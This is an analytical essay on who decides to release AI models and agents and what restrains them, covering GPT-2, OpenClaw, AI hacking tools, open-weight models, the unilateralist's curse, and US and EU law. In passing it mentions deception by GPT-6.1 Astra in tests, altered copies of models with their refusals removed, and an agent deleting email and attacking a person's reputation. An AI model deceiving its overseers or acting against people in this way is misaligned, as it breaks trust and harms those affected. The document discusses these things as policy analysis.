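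| Case | Who decided | What they tested | Who else could veto | What they could change afterwards | What they stood to gain or lose | Documented harm or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Credibility, detection, bias, use by extremists | Nobody outside the company | Later stages, until the last one | Attention; goodwill of academics | No strong evidence by November 2019 |
| Copies of GPT-2 | Leahy; Gokaslan and Cohen | Text prediction | Nobody | Everything for Leahy, who kept his copy; little for the others | Recognition | None known |
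| OpenClaw | Steinberger | Mainly his own use of it | Nobody | New versions, not old copies | Fame, later a job at OpenAI | Malicious add-ons, deleted email, an attack on a volunteer's reputation |
| HexStrike AI, CyberStrikeAI | One developer each | No known tests of misuse | Nobody | New versions, not forks | Recognition; a buyer for CyberStrikeAI | Use against real targets, in some cases successfully (CyberStrikeAI) |
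| gpt-oss, Inkling | OpenAI; Thinking Machines | Dangerous abilities, also after hostile retraining | Nobody outside the companies | New versions, not old copies | Users and goodwill; blame for misuse | Hundreds of gpt-oss copies without refusals |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Z.ai; Moonshot | Safeguards; hacking ability | Nobody outside the companies, as far as is known | New versions, not old copies | Customers for paid services | Altered copies of GLM-5.3, but no serious attack publicly tied to it by 6 October |
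| Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic; OpenAI | Hacking ability; honesty and staying within limits | Nobody outside the companies | Access, filters, the model itself | Sales; reputation | Deception in tests of GPT-6.1 Astra |

No outsider is known to have had the power to block a release in any of these cases. But people inside a company can object, and many companies have written rules they can cite. Zhang describes these rules, called frontier safety policies, as if-then commitments, such as restricting access to a model once it passes a certain test of hacking ability. Nobody knows yet whether companies will keep to them under pressure. A lone developer can adopt the same rule and drop it the same day, with no colleague to object.

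### Testing and monitoring

OpenAI could test gpt-oss by recruiting scientists and retraining it for harmful uses before publishing the weights. Leahy had free computing from Google and a few hundred euros of his own. This gap in resources remains about as wide for dangerous biology, but AI has narrowed it for ordinary software. Steinberger told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he ran between four and ten coding agents at a time, and the host put his output for January 2026 at 6,600 commits (recorded changes to the code), or one every four or five minutes of a sixteen-hour day. He could produce code as fast as a company's whole team but could not review it as thoroughly.

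AI can also help with the checking. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, an automated summary of a later talk by Steinberger, describes him testing NVIDIA's NemoClaw with the tool Codex Security, as an example of how quickly such a tool can find several ways through a security barrier. NVIDIA had far more staff than he did. So an individual who publishes an agent in 2026 has less excuse than one in 2019 for not checking the code for flaws first.

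Someone still has to check the flaws the search finds and fix the real ones. Few of the security reports Steinberger received included a useful fix. He thought AI agents had written many of them, but his team could not trust another AI to decide which were real, and a hurried fix could break the program. A company can order its staff to spend a month on this work. According to AI Engineer, Steinberger compared running the foundation to running a company without that authority, because volunteers can decline.

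After release, how much a developer can see of what people do with its tool depends more on whether it hosts the tool than on the developer's size. OpenAI can see how people use a model on its own servers, though it took a week to notice the break-in at Hugging Face. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, it knew little more about what people did with their copies than Steinberger knew about his users.

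### Lawsuits, money and reputation

Injured people prefer to sue a company because it can pay. But a hobbyist who publishes under his own name usually has no company to shield his savings from a claim, so a judgment that OpenAI could pay out of a day's revenue might bankrupt him. Open-source licences are meant to prevent this by supplying the software "as is", without any warranty. That may protect him against a user who accepted the licence, but much less against somebody like Scott Shambaugh, who never installed OpenClaw or accepted its licence.

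The threat of a lawsuit weighs most on companies and on individuals who use their real names. Anyone who wanted to sue the developer of HexStrike, who uses the pseudonym 0x4m4, would first have to find out who that person is.

Companies are also under more pressure to earn money, which can favor either releasing a model or withholding it. Z.ai gains customers by publishing a strong model, while Anthropic earns more by keeping its weights private. A company that withholds weights can still sell access to the model, using filters and keeping a list of its customers. Most individuals can't afford to host a large model or check thousands of users, so they often have to choose between publishing their work and keeping it to themselves. This makes openness more tempting for an individual than for a company with the same worries.

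Waiting to release a tool can be easier for an individual than for a company, because many individuals have no product to sell. Steinberger built OpenClaw for his own use and for fun. Somebody with no investors or launch date loses little by waiting six months. But people also want recognition, and software developers get it by publishing. OpenClaw brought Steinberger offers from large companies, and CyberStrikeAI found a buyer. Other programmers can notice these rewards even if neither developer planned for them.

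Reputation restrains a company because the company expects to sell to the same customers and answer to the same officials for years. It can also restrain an individual who is known by name and cares what others in his field think of him. Leahy cared about this, and a conversation changed his mind.

### Starting small

An individual's tool usually starts with few users, which gives its developer time to correct mistakes. Suppose a tool has 100 users in its first week, the number doubles every week, and each week a fault harms one user in 1,000. The developer can expect the first victim in about the fourth week, when there are 800 users. If the developer fixes the fault then, hardly anyone gets hurt. If not, the fault will harm about 51 people in the tenth week alone. A company that offers the same tool to a million people on the first day will harm about 1,000 of them in the first week.

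Starting small helps only while the tool has few users, and only if the developer looks for trouble during that time. OpenClaw had about a month of obscurity before it quickly became popular around New Year. Starting small also doesn't help if one skilled criminal can use the tool on thousands of victims.

Open code is the other advantage. Outsiders could examine OpenClaw line by line and found hundreds of flaws, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can examine Claude that way. Publishing a model's weights allows less inspection than publishing code, because even experts cannot tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers.

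### The unilateralist's curse

An individual may be as careful as any company, but there are far more individuals, and it takes only one of them to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a situation in which several people could each take the same step and all want what is best for everyone. If each acts on his own judgment, someone will take the step too often, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it.

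A real-life example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have brought rabbits to Australia and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin's rabbits began to breed.

Suppose a release would be harmful, N builders could each make it, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one releases is:

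1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 builders each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful tool, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With five builders, it is 23%. Perhaps a handful of companies can train a leading model, but hundreds of people can build an agent on top of one. If 100 of them could release the same harmful tool and each had a 1% chance of error, the chance of a release would be 63%, about the same as for 20 builders with a 5% chance each.

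The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. A builder who is about to release something that several competent people have chosen to withhold is in much the same position.

GPT-2 partly fits the pattern. Several groups reproduced the model, and a full-size copy became public because two students decided to publish theirs. As far as anyone can tell, that release did little harm, so they may have been right. The unilateralist's curse makes harmful releases more likely, but it doesn't mean that any particular release was a mistake.

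**Remedies.** Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They suggest three ways of following it:

- The builders can share what they know before anyone decides, as OpenAI and Leahy did. This is difficult when they don't know about each other, or when the information is itself dangerous.
- Each builder can allow for the curse privately by demanding a better result before acting. In one version of their model, a builder working alone should act if the estimated value of a release is above zero. With two builders, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1, which is as large as the typical error in an estimate.
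- Each can leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote, and comply even while disagreeing. Where no vote is possible, a builder can try to guess how it would go.

In 1974, American microbiologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. But they belonged to a fairly small profession whose members knew each other, which isn't true of AI developers spread across three continents.

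A much weaker rule would still greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken release. Suppose each of the 20 builders publishes only if one independent reviewer agrees, and the reviewer also wrongly approves harmful tools 5% of the time. Each builder's chance of a mistaken release falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance that any of the 20 makes one falls from 64% to about 5%. The reviewer has to be independent, because a friend who has read the same optimistic blog posts will tend to make the same mistake.

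### When deference does harm

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that much of what people now regard as progress began with somebody who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. He would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result.

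*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes this argument further and adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis to the list. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way, and that a general rule of deference would add another. The essay concludes that anyone who wants to stop a release should argue from its specific dangers.

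Some of these examples prove less than they appear to. One commenter on the essay observes that the curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about the facts. The officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were partly protecting themselves. People are also more likely to remember lone dissenters who turned out to be right than those who turned out to be wrong, such as the ones who released rabbits. And a bad decision about a secret history does less harm than a bad decision about a virus.

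The objection still holds for most software. In the reviewer example, suppose reviewers also wrongly object to one good tool in five. That is a large loss to accept to prevent the small harm an ordinary program might do, but a small one if the tool could help someone cause an epidemic. Another commenter sensibly suggests that people "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own opinions but consulting others before doing anything drastic.

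*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects every group of agents, however they reason. Builders who allow for the curse can avoid much of the damage. But to do so, they have to know roughly how many others are in the same position, and OpenAI mostly could not find that out even about copies of its own model.

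### Whom American law reaches

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, it applies to a "person" who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The developer must publish a short report with each new model. A developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework and report its assessments of catastrophic risk.

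An individual counts as a person, but no hobbyist is likely to come near the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million.

The law does not exempt open models. It counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available for copying or modification, which includes open-weight releases. But someone who downloads a very large model and strips out its refusals is probably not covered, because the definition depends on how much computing power that person has used. The $4,400 retraining of GLM-5.3 would fall far short of the required amount.

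New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds as California's law and similar duties, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Polk, its penalties are aimed at large developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it gives injured people no right to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, under which a developer whose model was modified by an unrelated person may explain in its incident report what it does not know. The quoted passage mentions no duties for the person who made the change.

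These laws require disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which stricter rules would work. Under this approach, a developer can comply in full and still publish a dangerous model. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California law sets no standard a model must meet before release. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory outside checks and kill switches, but a kill switch would not affect weights that people had already downloaded. Any binding rule would also face opposition from the US Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws.

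### European rules for open-source developers

Three European laws treat open-source work more gently, and all of them draw a line somewhere between a hobby and a business.

| Law | What open-source developers escape | Who stays covered |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Most duties for free and open-source AI systems; some documentation duties for open models | High-risk and prohibited systems, systems that must disclose that they are AI, and models with "systemic risk" |
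| Cyber Resilience Act | All duties, if they supply the software outside a commercial activity | Companies that sell it or build it into products; lighter duties for organisations that support it |
| New Product Liability Directive | Liability without fault, if they supply the software outside a commercial activity | Companies that supply it commercially or build it into products |

The AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption disappears if the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for many high-risk systems will now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. So even an individual whose open-source tool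 counts as high-risk, for instance because it sorts job applications, has more time to comply.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and most other duties follow in December 2027. A volunteer who contributes code to a free program has no duties under the act. The OpenClaw Foundation might count as an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines.

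The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation if a defective program injures them or destroys their private data, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If a company sells a photo organiser built on a free agent, and the agent wipes a family's pictures, the family can claim from the company. If the family had installed the free agent directly from a hobbyist, they could not claim from the hobbyist under the directive, but they could still try a negligence claim under national law.

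This division of responsibility is reasonable when a business sells the hobbyist's work to the public, because the business earns money from the product and can afford to check it. But it protects nobody when people install the free version themselves, which is how OpenClaw spread.

### Strong models below the threshold

The American laws are based on the assumption that dangerous models need enormous computing power to train. That was reasonable in 2023, when the Biden administration first used the figure of 10^26 and no model on the market had reached it. Kaplan (2026) has since revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

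Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer legally, because its largest models may well exceed the threshold. But the duties apply to each frontier model, and a model below the threshold isn't one. Anthropic could release it in California without the report the law would require for a larger and possibly weaker model.

Open models can stay well below the American threshold for training operations. A common estimate of those operations multiplies the parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. By this estimate, a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and learns from 30 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about 7% of that threshold and also below the European one.

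Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, gives another reason to expect gaps. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered such models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026. The threshold will also cover a growing number of unremarkable models, perhaps 200 by 2030. Maldonado proposes that CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a definition based on what models can do and keep it up to date.

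She is right about the threshold's faults, but a developer knows before training begins how much computing power it will use, whereas the abilities she would measure instead show up only in tests, which somebody has to run and pay for. Another simple measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set limits partly by this measure, but Kaplan points out that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a limit based on loss alone would have applied equally to both, although only GLM-5.3 could take control of programs in Anthropic's tests.

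### One person's agent on a company's model

Suppose a programmer publishes a free AI agent, a user connects it to a model hosted by a company, and the agent empties a stranger's account. The programmer, the user and the company all contributed to the loss, and each can blame another.

The programmer, who trained no model, is not a frontier developer under California's SB 53. The model's developer may be one, but the law requires it to report to the state, not to compensate the stranger. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. In any case, a single emptied account would fall far below the threshold of a billion dollars in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

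In Europe the programmer is exempt from the product liability rules if the agent was not part of a business. The model's provider sells a service and could be liable, but the stranger would have to show that the model was defective, and the provider would answer that the model followed the agent's instructions. The user chose to run the agent and is often the easiest to hold responsible, but if the user is anonymous, like the owner of MJ Rathbun, the stranger may have nobody to sue.

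None of this makes the programmer blameless, and a court might still find that leaving out an obvious safeguard was negligent. But if a lone developer asks only "could I be punished for this?", the answer will usually be no.

### What else can hold an individual back

The code-hosting platforms GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a tool on the day somebody complains. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from a notoriously abusive section of the forum 4chan and put it on Hugging Face, which soon blocked downloads. People who already had the model could still pass it on. GitHub has been more hesitant to remove hacking tools. In 2021 it deleted a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's email server, and many security staff protested. GitHub then changed its rules to explicitly permit such code, except where attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver an attack. Both CyberStrikeAI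 and ARTEX stayed up until their owners took them down. Removing a tool does the most good in the first few hours, before it has been copied hundreds of times, but platforms usually don't know about it that early.

A model provider can enforce its terms by cutting off an agent or an abusive customer within minutes, without a court's permission. Google did this to the group that was trying out HexStrike. Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions because of cost, but the decision still shows how much a provider can do to a popular tool. Cutting off access doesn't stop users who spread their requests among several providers or run an open model, and it becomes less effective as open models improve.

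A developer can publish a model under a licence that forbids certain uses. Stable Diffusion's 2022 licence, for example, forbade using it to exploit or harm children. Altered open image models have nonetheless become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images, so the people the clause was aimed at evidently ignored it. Licences work better on companies, because their lawyers read them. An individual developer who wanted to enforce a licence would also have to find the offender and pay for a lawsuit, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. These restrictions also inconvenience honest users, because software that carries them doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, and some projects refuse to include it.

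A foundation can hire staff and make sure that no release depends on one tired person. The OpenClaw Foundation has done some of this. Steinberger chose maintainers from several companies so that no single company would control the project, but he still makes the decisions. Months after the worst incidents, the foundation was struggling to open a bank account. Foundations are set up for projects that are already successful, long after their first release.

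**Shared security help** has the best record of the five against accidental flaws. AI Engineer reports that Steinberger particularly credited NVIDIA's engineers for sorting through reports and strengthening the code, work that his volunteers could not have managed alone. It doesn't stop a developer who wants to publish an attack tool, and accepting help from strangers is also risky. The maintainer of XZ Utils, a small compression program found on most Linux systems, was worn out when a volunteer calling himself Jia Tan began sending him improvements. Over about two years Jia Tan earned the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 he secretly added a back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it five weeks later because his logins took half a second too long.
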